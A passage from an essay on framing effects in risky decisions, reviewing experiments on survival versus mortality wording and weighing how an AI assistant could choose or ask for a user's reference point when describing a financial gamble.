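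A picture seems to help if it shows both outcomes. In a study of 141 students, Gamliel and Kreiner found that a pie chart highlighting only the passes or only the failures produced nearly as large a framing effect as words did (0.94 against 1.08). When the text and the chart each gave both outcomes, the effect disappeared.

Framing effects also depend on what people pay attention to. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (Kreiner and Gamliel, 2018) reports that a question pointing people directly to the other half of the description eliminated the effect, while a question on an unrelated topic only reduced it. An assistant could do something similar by asking a patient how many people in 100 would not survive the operation. This would probably work better than a general warning, although McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) suggested that making doctors and patients aware of the effect could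 help reduce it.

All these participants were rating one thing, whereas Maya has to choose between a sure offer and a gamble. DeKay still found a framing effect in choices of that type after describing every option completely. Showing her both sides should shrink the effect but may not eliminate it.

### Which way do choices move?

The review *Describing treatment effects to patients* covers 40 experiments and finds that people were about 1.5 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read death figures. In several experiments, people who read both figures made choices close to those of people who read only survival figures, not near the middle as might be expected if showing both were neutral.

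Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave 404 first-year medical students in China a hypothetical choice between surgery and radiation therapy for cancer. Of every 100 patients who have surgery, 50 survive the operation and 40 are alive after five years. All 100 survive radiation therapy, but only 20 are alive after five years. Students read these outcomes as numbers of survivors, deaths or both, and either chose for themselves or advised a patient. They answered on a scale from 1 (confidently radiation) to 6 (confidently surgery).

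| Average answer | Survivors only | Both | Deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |

Among the advisers, the combined wording moved answers about 70% of the way from the deaths-only average to the survivors-only average. Among students choosing for themselves, the differences between wordings were small enough to be due to chance. The paper describes the interaction between role and wording as significant in its abstract but not significant in its results section, so it is unclear whether the two roles really differ. The combined wording gave the number who survive the operation before the number who die, which may partly explain why it worked like the survival wording.

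Other experiments found a similar pattern. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, gave 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia graphs of survival over time, mortality over time, or both. Peng and colleagues report that people who saw only the mortality graphs were less likely to want preventive surgery than the other two groups. In a 1989 experiment by O'Connor, people found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable when they read only about deaths than when they read only about survival or about both.

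The pattern has exceptions. In an online experiment with 298 people, Peters, Hart and Fraenkel (2011, *Informing Patients*) found that describing a drug's risks in both positive and negative terms made the drug seem riskier than positive wording alone but less risky than negative wording alone.

The lean toward survival has at least two possible explanations. People may understand survival figures better, in which case the groups who saw only deaths were the misinformed ones, or they may prefer to dwell on the comforting half. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) describes an interview study in which 25 of 26 participants preferred positive framing and one preferred a mixture. The experiments can't separate the two explanations because each person saw only one version.

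### Length and understanding

Armstrong's jurors answered questions about the graphs more accurately if they had seen survival curves, alone or with mortality curves, than if they had seen only mortality curves. A second frame therefore helps people who would otherwise see only a confusing one, but it's less clear that it helps people who already have a good one.

Van de Water and colleagues reviewed 28 studies on informing cancer patients. Three experiments in their review suggest that people understand graphs better when they have less to process at one time. In one, people who saw the results of four treatments two at a time were more accurate than people who saw all four at once. In another, people judged the total chance of surviving more accurately from graphs that showed only survival than from graphs that also showed deaths and their causes.

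The most direct test in that review of showing several frames is a 2003 experiment by Chao on chemotherapy. Suppose a treatment cuts deaths from 15 in 100 to 12 in 100. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that it lowers her risk of dying by a fifth, lowers that risk by 3 percentage points, raises her chance of survival from 85% to 88%, or saves one life for every 33 patients treated. Chao's participants first saw one such format and later saw all four. The relative figure, such as "a fifth", made people more willing to endorse chemotherapy. Once everyone had seen all four, treatment choices no longer differed significantly between the groups, but people found the four together more confusing than one.

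Agreement between the groups isn't strong evidence of better choices, because by the end they had all read the same information. Zhang and colleagues' language models also gave nearly consistent advice once every question contained both probabilities. Van de Water's team rated Chao's experiment low in quality, along with all three studies they found on how positive and negative wording of survival figures affects treatment choice.

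Extra figures can help when they add new information. In another study in the review, patients could see their expected survival as a single median or as three scenarios (best case, most likely and worst case). They found the scenarios easier to understand, and 48% wanted both formats, 40% only the scenarios and 5% only the median. Maya's totals add nothing new if she already knows her balance, but they would for someone who has lost track of their savings.

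Some guidance goes further than this evidence supports. The review *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* reports that one team recommends presenting both positive and negative outcomes and that two existing patient decision aids do so, but the reported results do not include the aids' effect on patients.

### Which frame goes first, and which to include

The train station result suggests that the first frame in a list can affect how people read the rest. An assistant could randomize the order so that one order doesn't push a million users in the same direction, but the order would still influence each user. There is better evidence for putting both outcomes in one chart or asking a short question about the second half.

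Choosing which frames to show is harder, because Maya's offer can be described relative to any starting level. Suppose she counts losses double when she reads about gains and losses, but uses logarithmic utility when she reads about totals.

| Description | What she would choose |
|---|---|
| Changes from her $40,000 | Sure $500 |
| Differences from taking the sure offer | Sure $500 |
| Total savings | Gamble |
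| Gains over the worst result, $38,000 | Gamble |
| Shortfalls from the best result, $44,000 | Gamble |

A user who treats the list as a vote would choose the gamble, three to two. Without the last two rows, she would take the $500, two to one. A broker could therefore present five accurate frames, look balanced, and still determine her choice by selecting which frames to include.

The broker could also describe the loss as a cost. Maya's gamble is the same as paying $2,000 for an even chance of getting $6,000 back. Kahneman and Tversky asked 132 undergraduates whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5, and whether they would pay $5 for a lottery with a 10% chance to win $100. The two offers are identical, yet 55 students answered the two questions differently, and 42 of those rejected the gamble but accepted the lottery.

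The assistant should probably show a frame only if it connects to something in the user's life. For Maya, that would include changes from her savings, her totals, and a comparison with any payout she had budgeted around. She has never had $44,000, and nothing in her plans starts from $38,000, so the assistant can leave out those two rows.

### When the frames disagree

Some disagreements between frames come from a mistake or an incomplete view, and the user can drop the frame that caused it. The theater problem seems to be an example. Other disagreements reflect something the user cares about, such as the annoyance of paying twice for the same seat. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that such feelings may be a legitimate reason to choose differently, but noted that the feelings can change on reflection.

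In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, 68% of 88 people said they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% of another 93 said they would do so to save $5 on a $125 one. Someone proud of the first saving may enjoy it less once she notices that she wouldn't make the same trip to save $10 on a $200 purchase. For this reason they called comparing frames "a useful reflective device", but they did not claim that the comparison always produces one right answer.

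Sometimes the user has no settled preference for the frames to reveal. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people can't know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. A list of frames alone does little to help them do this, so the assistant should also say what the disagreement between the frames depends on. For Maya, it could write: "These descriptions favor different choices because of the possible $2,000 loss. If losing money would bother you more than about 1.5 times as much as winning the same amount would please you, the $500 is probably better for you. If you care most about your total savings over the long run, the gamble is probably better."

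She can answer that from what she knows about her rent, her job and her temper. If she is still torn, like the people who reread the disease problem, she at least knows that neither wording alone should decide the matter. A full reconsideration procedure like the Cornell one would help her more, but it takes about an hour.

### One frame when they agree, several when they don't

These difficulties suggest that the assistant should first work out privately what the user would probably choose under each reasonable frame. If every frame leads to the same choice, it should give one short, complete description. Otherwise, it should show the conflicting frames and explain what the conflict depends on.

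Suppose the broker raises the prize, so that Maya has an even chance of gaining $9,000 or losing $2,000. Measured from her savings, she should gamble unless she weighs losses more than 4 times as heavily as gains. Measured from the sure offer, the threshold is 3.4 times. Measured by total savings, even someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 6, about the level of the typical saver who used the distribution builder, would find the gamble as good as having about $41,500, which is more than the sure $40,500. The reasonable frames lead to the same choice for nearly everyone, so one sentence is enough, as long as it mentions the possible loss.

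For her original offer, however, the limits are 1.5 and 1.4. The average person weighs losses about twice as heavily as gains, but many people fall on either side of those limits, so the assistant should show the conflict.

For this, the assistant needs only a plausible range for Maya's attitude to losses, and it has to check whether the answer changes within that range. It also needs her approximate total wealth, any debts, any figure she was counting on, and other large risks she faces. If it leaves one out, the frames can seem to agree when they don't. If Maya also owed the $33,000 student loan, the bigger gamble would leave her with $16,000 or $5,000, against $7,500 from the sure offer. With a coefficient of 6, she would value that gamble at only about $5,740. The assistant would therefore have to ask about debts before settling on the short answer.

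The assistant may need only one frame when the gamble pays less on average than the sure offer. If a person counts losses double and their value curve is otherwise straight, every starting level favors the sure offer, so the frames agree. This shortcut fails when the value curve bends and all the outcomes appear as losses. Kahneman and Tversky report that a large majority preferred an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800, although the gamble loses $50 more on average. The shortcut also fails for the many people who give gains more weight than losses.

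The rule requires the assistant to predict what Maya would choose, and OpenAI's Model Spec warns against treating such a prediction as a decision she has already made. Here the prediction affects only the length of the answer, and Maya still chooses. But a broker could abuse the rule by assuming such a narrow range of attitudes that its frames always agreed, so the developer would need to publish the range. No experiment described here has tested whether people choose better under this rule than under a fixed frame.

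### When is the extra length worth it?

Suppose showing several frames adds a minute of reading, which a user values at 50 cents, and leads 5 in 100 users to switch to an option they would stand by. The longer answer is worthwhile if switching is worth at least $10 to each of those five. One frame is enough for an even chance of gaining $30 or losing $20, which pays only $5 on average. Maya's offer is well above the $10 threshold. The gamble beats the sure offer by $500 on average payoff, and the sure offer beats the gamble by $500 if losses count double, so a wrong choice costs her about $500 on either view.

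Confusion changes this calculation more than reading time does. If the longer answer confuses 3 in 100 users into making a choice they would regret, the net benefit falls to 2 in 100 and the break-even point rises to $25. If it confuses as many users as it helps, no stake is high enough to justify it, because larger stakes increase the harm from mistakes along with the benefit of corrections. For a large decision, the assistant should therefore present the conflicting frames one after another, rather than all at once, and check that the user can say what might happen to her.

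Survival figures need no such calculation. Adding "and 10 of every 100 die" to "90 of every 100 survive" takes one clause, and a patient who read only the survival figure would miss the plainest statement of the risk.

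## Does asking the user to choose the reference point only move the problem?

The assistant could also ask Maya which starting level to use, and then describe her options from there. People count from different levels, and with this user-chosen reference point the developer doesn't have to guess hers. But the wording of the question could sway Maya's answer, just as the wording of the offer could have swayed her choice.

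### What the assistant would ask

Suppose the assistant asks Maya, before describing anything, "I can show each result as a gain or a loss, but I need an amount to measure from. Should I use what you have today, an amount you are saving for, or something else?" Once she answers, it subtracts that amount from each possible total and reports the differences with their probabilities. It should still give the totals so she can check the arithmetic.

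The question could come with examples, as it does here, or let Maya think of an amount herself. The assistant could ask when she signs up, when she brings an offer, or after it has described the offer. It could forget her answer or store it, either as a figure ($40,000) or as a rule (whatever is in her account that day). A stored figure goes out of date. Collins, in *Reference dependence*, asks readers how they would feel a week after winning the lottery and then a year after. The effect of a shock fades as people get used to it, and their reference point shifts too.

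Planning software has asked users for reference points since at least the early 1980s. The user states the results she would like, and the program looks for achievable plans close to them. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system that lets people do something similar in ordinary language, to help a food delivery company weigh late deliveries against couriers' travel time. A language model turns requests such as "find a balancing solution" into settings for the software, shows the user those settings, and keeps a history so that she can go back to an earlier plan. These plans aren't gambles, and another language model played the user in the comparison with older methods, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would cope with such questions.

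The system misread a request in one session. The user asked three times for the shortest possible delivery delay, and each time the model gave delay a heavy weight without putting it first. It put delay first only when the user named the technical method for doing so. An assistant could similarly misread Maya if she says "I don't want to go backwards", because "backwards" could mean below the $40,000 she has today or below what she had in January.

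### Five honest answers

Suppose Maya began the year with $38,500 and needs $43,000 for the deposit on a flat. She had guessed that the broker's offer would leave her with about $41,000, and she couldn't manage on less than $30,000. The table shows her truthful answers to five reasonable questions, and how she would value her options given each answer if she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains.

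| The assistant asks | Her answer | Sure $500 | Gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the least you could manage on? | $30,000 | 10,500 | 11,000 | Gamble |
| What did you start the year with? | $38,500 | 2,000 | 2,250 | Gamble |
| What do you have now? | $40,000 | 500 | 0 | Sure $500 |
| What did you think the offer would leave you with? | $41,000 | −1,000 | −1,500 | Sure $500 |
| How much are you trying to save? | $43,000 | −5,000 | −4,500 | Gamble |

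Maya takes the $500 if she counts from anywhere between $39,000 and $42,000. Outside that range she gambles.

To see why, start at $38,000, where both options are pure gains and the gamble is worth $500 more on average. Each dollar added to the starting level lowers the value of the sure offer by $1 and the value of the gamble by $1.50, because half the time she gains a dollar less and half the time she loses a dollar more, which counts double. The two options are equal in value at $39,000, after which the sure offer is worth more. Above $40,500 the sure offer is itself a loss, so each further dollar lowers its value by $2, while the gamble's value still falls by $1.50. The two are equal again at $42,000.

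The range is wider for people who mind losses more. If losses weigh three times as much as gains, it runs from $38,500 to $42,500. If they weigh less than 1.4 times as much, it disappears, and the person gambles whatever reference point she uses. But if she counts from $43,000, she gambles however much she minds losses. As when she expected to gain $3,000, the average shortfall is the same for both options, so the weight she puts on losses doesn't affect her choice, and only the gamble gives her an even chance of beating the target. A broker that wanted her to gamble could ask what she was saving for instead of praising the gamble.

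### The regress argument

If the question can settle the choice, asking may not have solved anything. The argument goes like this:

1. The reference point in a description can change which risky option a person chooses.
2. An assistant that picks the reference point can therefore sway the choice, so it should ask the user to pick one.
3. To ask, the assistant needs a wording, some examples (or none), an order for them, and an answer to assume if the user doesn't reply.
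4. Each of these is itself a frame, since other versions would be just as accurate and would lead some users to a different answer.
5. The assistant could let the user choose between versions of the question, but only by asking another question with the same needs.
6. So at some point the developer has to choose a frame that can sway the user's decision.

Decades of experiments support the claim about reference points, and any question has to be worded somehow. An open question such as "What amount should I compare the results with?" avoids having to choose and order examples, but many users will ignore it or write "just tell me which is better". The assistant then needs a default, which is what the question was supposed to replace.

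Different versions of the question probably do get different answers, but this is an empirical claim, and the size of the differences matters a great deal. Even if some frame always remains, it might have only a tenth of the effect of the original one. Nor does it follow that all frames are equally good. The review *Framing* discusses how people can argue rationally about which frame to use, and a developer can do the same for the wording of a question.

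The argument also assumes that a different answer leads to a different decision, which is true of Maya's offer but not of every offer. With the broker's larger prize of $9,000, nearly everyone would gamble whatever the starting level. A biased question would then not harm her, and the assistant would have no reason to ask it.

### Is the question less sensitive than the description?

One reply to the regress is that people may be harder to sway when they state their own reference point than when they read about gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1981 that the frame a person adopts depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's own norms, habits and characteristics. If Maya already judges outcomes against her deposit, a well-made question may reveal that reference point without creating it.

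A modest push would also leave many answers on the same side of the $42,000 line. Suppose Maya would say $40,000 if left alone, and the broker's question mentions $44,000 as an example. The example would change her decision only if it pulled her answer more than halfway toward $44,000. But if she would have said $41,800, a nudge of a few hundred dollars would be enough. A more extreme example would need to move her a smaller fraction of the way. If the question mentioned $50,000, moving a fifth of the way from $40,000 would bring her to the line.

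Research on similar questions has found such pulls. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied a method in which an analyst asks for the level that lies halfway in value between two others, such as the salary that feels midway in value between $40,000 and $80,000 to a job seeker. The analyst normally suggests a figure to start from. In an experiment with 320 people, the suggestion changed how they valued the levels, which changed the overall scores of the options they were comparing. Adding a second suggestion to counter the first, or making no suggestion, reduced the effect.

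Sun and colleagues also describe a 1997 experiment by Buchanan and Corner on two ways of searching for a preferred plan. The starting plan had a significant influence on where people ended up when the method began from a fixed plan, but not when it let them explore freely. An assistant should therefore leave figures out of its question where it can. The user may still bring her own figures, such as a remembered price, and people often trust those more. Countering them is awkward, because a far-fetched second figure may make people overcorrect and extra figures make the question more tiring.

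The same difficulty affects questions about how much risk a user will accept. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI agent could show the user a list of paired choices in which the risk gradually changes, and note where she switches from one option to the other. A travel planner, for example, could find out how much risk of a missed flight she would accept for a shorter journey. The paper warns that the order and range of the list may influence her, perhaps by leading people to pick bets that come later. A slider is an alternative, but its handle usually needs a starting position, which may also influence her.

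The evidence on wording is less encouraging. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, participants chose whether to describe a glass as half full or half empty. Of 100 people in a group with a low reference point, 40% chose "half full", compared with 21% of 100 people in a group with a high one. The reference point set by the researchers influenced the description even though participants were free to choose it.

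*Problem representation, frame preference and risky choice* (1990) comes closer to what an assistant would do. In two experiments with 117 British and 191 Dutch students, it tests whether people who prefer to describe a problem in terms of losses take more risk than people who prefer to describe it in terms of gains. There was weak support for this in problems about human lives and none in more everyday ones. In the second experiment, the wording students saw first substantially affected their choices, whichever wording they preferred.

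If that holds for assistants, Maya's answer will have little effect once she has read the offer in someone else's words, such as the broker's advertisement. The assistant should ask her before it describes the offer, but by then she will already have seen the advertisement.

In these experiments, people could express a preference for a kind of wording, but they couldn't name a dollar amount to count from and then choose between options like Maya's. A direct test would need four groups. Two would read the offer in different frames, and two would first answer differently worded questions about their reference point. If the choices of the second two groups differed less from each other than those of the first two, asking would have reduced the problem.

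### Choosing before any offer arrives

A second reply is that if Maya picks her reference point in January, before she knows what anyone will offer her, nobody can have chosen it to make a particular offer look good. A broker that wanted to favor one gamble wouldn't yet know how to slant the question.

This protects her much better from a stranger's one-off offer than from a company that sells the same kind of product all year. A broker that always offers a gamble alongside a small sure payment knows that a high starting level helps it, so it could ask every new client about their dreams for the next five years and store the answers.

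An early answer also has to fit offers of very different sizes. Suppose the assistant has stored the $43,000 for the flat, and Maya gets an even chance of gaining $30 or losing $20. Both results leave her far short of the deposit, so the doubling applies equally to both and she accepts. If it had stored "whatever I have today", she would decline. A distant target effectively turns off her loss aversion for every small risk, which she may not have intended when she mentioned the flat.

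Storing the answer saves effort. If answering takes a minute, which she values at 50 cents, asking her once instead of before each of 100 such offers would reduce the cost from $50 a year to 50 cents. But the stored answer would then affect every offer. With today's balance as her starting level, she would turn down all 100, which would cost her far more than answering the questions. The assistant should therefore ask her about the stored level again when a decision is large or her circumstances have changed.

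### When the user chooses a goal

The deposit is a goal, and people do seem to judge results against goals. Heath et al. (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argue that a goal divides results into gains and losses, as the starting level does in prospect theory. They present evidence that goals also produce loss aversion and the flattening of the value curve. In Collins's retelling of one of their problems, two women usually do 25 sit-ups each, and one day one of them sets herself a goal. She is still used to doing 25, but she can now fall short of her goal.

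The flattening can make Maya too keen to gamble. Suppose she counts from $43,000 and has to choose between a sure $500 and an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $2,400. With amounts raised to the power 0.88 and losses doubled, the sure $500 leaves a shortfall worth about −1,955. The gamble reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves a shortfall worth about −3,851, which averages −1,925. She therefore prefers the gamble, although it pays only $300 on average.

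Whether this is a mistake depends on her deadline for the deposit. If the landlord will give the flat to someone else unless she has the full amount this week, $42,900 really is little better than $40,500, and the gamble may be her best chance. If she could wait a few more months, the goal has distorted the choice. People often set goals well above what they have achieved so far, so asking about goals will tend to produce high starting levels.

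People may also choose goals to control themselves. Alexander Koch and Julia Nafziger's *Self-Regulation through Goal Setting* (2008) models someone who gives too much weight to the present and so has trouble sticking to plans. In their model, a goal helps her because falling short would hurt, but this also makes goals painful. *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism* (Suvorov and van de Ven, 2008) reaches a similar result. The goal works as a purely internal commitment, without any reputation to protect, and the best goal can sometimes look dysfunctional to an outsider.

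*Goal-setting and self-control* (Hsiaw, 2013) models a person choosing when to stop, such as a saver deciding when to cash in an investment. In that model, people who overweight the present stop too early. A goal makes them wait longer, and sometimes longer than is good for them. For people who don't overweight the present, judging outcomes against a goal only makes things worse. Asking every user for a goal would therefore burden people who don't need one, but a user who offers one may have a good reason.

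Some experimental evidence supports choosing in advance. *Self-set Goals are Effective Self-Regulation Tools Despite Goal Revision* reports an online experiment in which people worked more if they had set a goal a few days before a task than if they set it at the start, even though they later revised the early goals. An assistant that stored Maya's January figure could expect it to influence her somewhat, and could expect her to change it. However, the task was work, and the result may not carry over to gambles.

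The assistant's question also assumes that Maya has only one reference point. In their review of research on loss aversion, *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018) suggest that people may use several at once, and that the status quo isn't necessarily neutral. Maya may care about both her $40,000 and her deposit. The sure offer is ahead by 500 measured from her savings, and the gamble is ahead by 500 measured from the deposit. If she gives the two equal weight, the options tie, and a slightly greater weight on either reference point decides the choice. The assistant could also ask for the weights, but few people could give them.

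### Does choosing give her authority?

Perhaps it doesn't matter much that the question influenced Maya, as long as the choice was hers. People make most decisions under some influence, and those decisions still count as theirs. A developer who sets the reference point without telling her decides for her. If she sets it herself, she knows there was a choice, can change it, and can complain if the assistant ignores it.

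But a user has authority over a decision only insofar as she knows what she is deciding. If she picks "an amount I'm saving for", she may think she has only chosen a style of presentation. She hasn't agreed to gamble, although in Maya's case that choice leads to the gamble. The assistant could warn her: "You'll probably prefer the gamble if we measure from $43,000 and the $500 if we measure from today's savings." But once she has read that, she can pick the starting level that gives the result she wants, and it would have been simpler to ask whether she wanted to gamble.

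This is a weakness in the idea, but asking can still help. Maya may find it easier to say what her money is for than how she feels about an even chance of losing $2,000. Her answer can also give her a reason for her choice that she can check against the facts, such as whether the landlord will hold the flat. Ceyhan similarly argues for keeping the system's settings visible, so that the user can see how it interpreted her words and correct it. An assistant that stated the starting level next to every gain and loss would let Maya do the same.

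The user's authority also depends on her not stopping too soon. Ceyhan cites 1997 observations by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius that people using interactive planning methods often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied, tired or more sensitive to losses than to gains. Their starting point may affect where they stop. A user who could change her reference point at any time may never do so.

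### Requiring an answer

The assistant could refuse to describe the offer until the user chooses a reference point. Research on retirement saving shows how much requiring a choice can change behavior. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied new employees choosing whether to join a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan in the United States. Usually, new employees stay out of the plan until they sign up. Requiring an explicit choice raised initial enrollment by 28 percentage points. Three months after hiring, savings looked as they would have after thirty months under the usual procedure.

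This is strong evidence that the default for people who don't respond can matter a great deal. It also shows that an organization can do without a default, at least when it can require a reply. It doesn't show that requiring a choice removes framing, because someone still had to design the form.

Carroll and colleagues also concluded that requiring a choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and want very different things, while a default works better when people understand little about finance. Reference points probably vary a lot between users, which favors asking. But procrastination is less of a problem for someone who has just asked an assistant for help, and many people who ask about investments know little about them. An inexperienced user who has to name a starting level may choose the first example, or give up on the conversation and accept the broker's offer.

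A required question is also a greater burden in a conversation than on a form. An employee fills in the form once, while someone asking about an operation may be frightened and in a hurry. If the patient whose walking is getting worse must choose whether to compare her options with how far she can walk today or with how far her doctors expect her to walk in a year, she may feel that the assistant is asking her to accept the decline before she is ready.

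### Guessing from past behavior

An assistant that remembers a user's past choices could infer the reference point from them instead of asking. But one choice reveals very little. If Maya took the gamble last year, she may have been measuring gains and losses from her $43,000 deposit and weighting losses twice as heavily as gains, or measuring from her $40,000 savings and weighting losses only 1.4 times as heavily.

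Another offer, an even chance of gaining $30 or losing $25, could distinguish these two explanations. If she counts from the deposit, she accepts, because both results fall short of the deposit and the offer gains $2.50 on average. If she counts from her savings, she declines, because she values the offer at −2.50. The assistant would need several such choices, made while her circumstances stayed the same.

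Even researchers with experimental data struggle to infer a person's reference point. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) fits a reference-point rule to each participant in an earlier experiment, choosing from six candidates that include the status quo, the gamble's average payoff and the gamble itself. Its individual estimates are noisier than those of the original researchers, whose method also drew on the other participants' choices. A user's chat history would be much worse evidence than an experiment designed for the purpose.

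People may not be consistent enough to predict. *Predictable or Not?* reports an experiment in which 105 people answered a money problem and a similar medical one, both worded positively. Of the 69 who chose the safe option with money, 44 (64%) also chose it in the medical problem. Of the 36 who took the risk with money, 19 (53%) chose the safe medical option. The researchers concluded that one decision didn't predict the other. An assistant shouldn't assume that Maya's choices about her savings predict much about the choices she would make if she were ill.

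The words a user chooses are also a weak clue to their reference point. If an assistant's users were split evenly between low and high reference points, and described things as the participants in the glass experiment did, inferring a low reference point from "half full" would be right 66% of the time. Inferring a high one from "half empty" would be right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

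The assistant's guess can also reflect its own earlier influence. If Maya declined last year because the assistant had measured everything from her balance, her refusal was more a response to that description than a sign of her own preferences. An assistant that treated the refusal as evidence of her reference point would keep measuring from her balance, and each new refusal would seem to confirm its guess.

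For a small decision, it may still be better for the assistant to guess the reference point than to ask, provided that it states the guess and shows how it affects the choice. It could write: "I'm measuring from the $40,000 you have today. You told me in January that you need $43,000 for a flat, and if that is still what matters, the gamble may suit you better." Maya can then correct the reference point without having to think of one herself. But the assistant has again put one reference point first, and a user who doesn't read to the end will see only that one.
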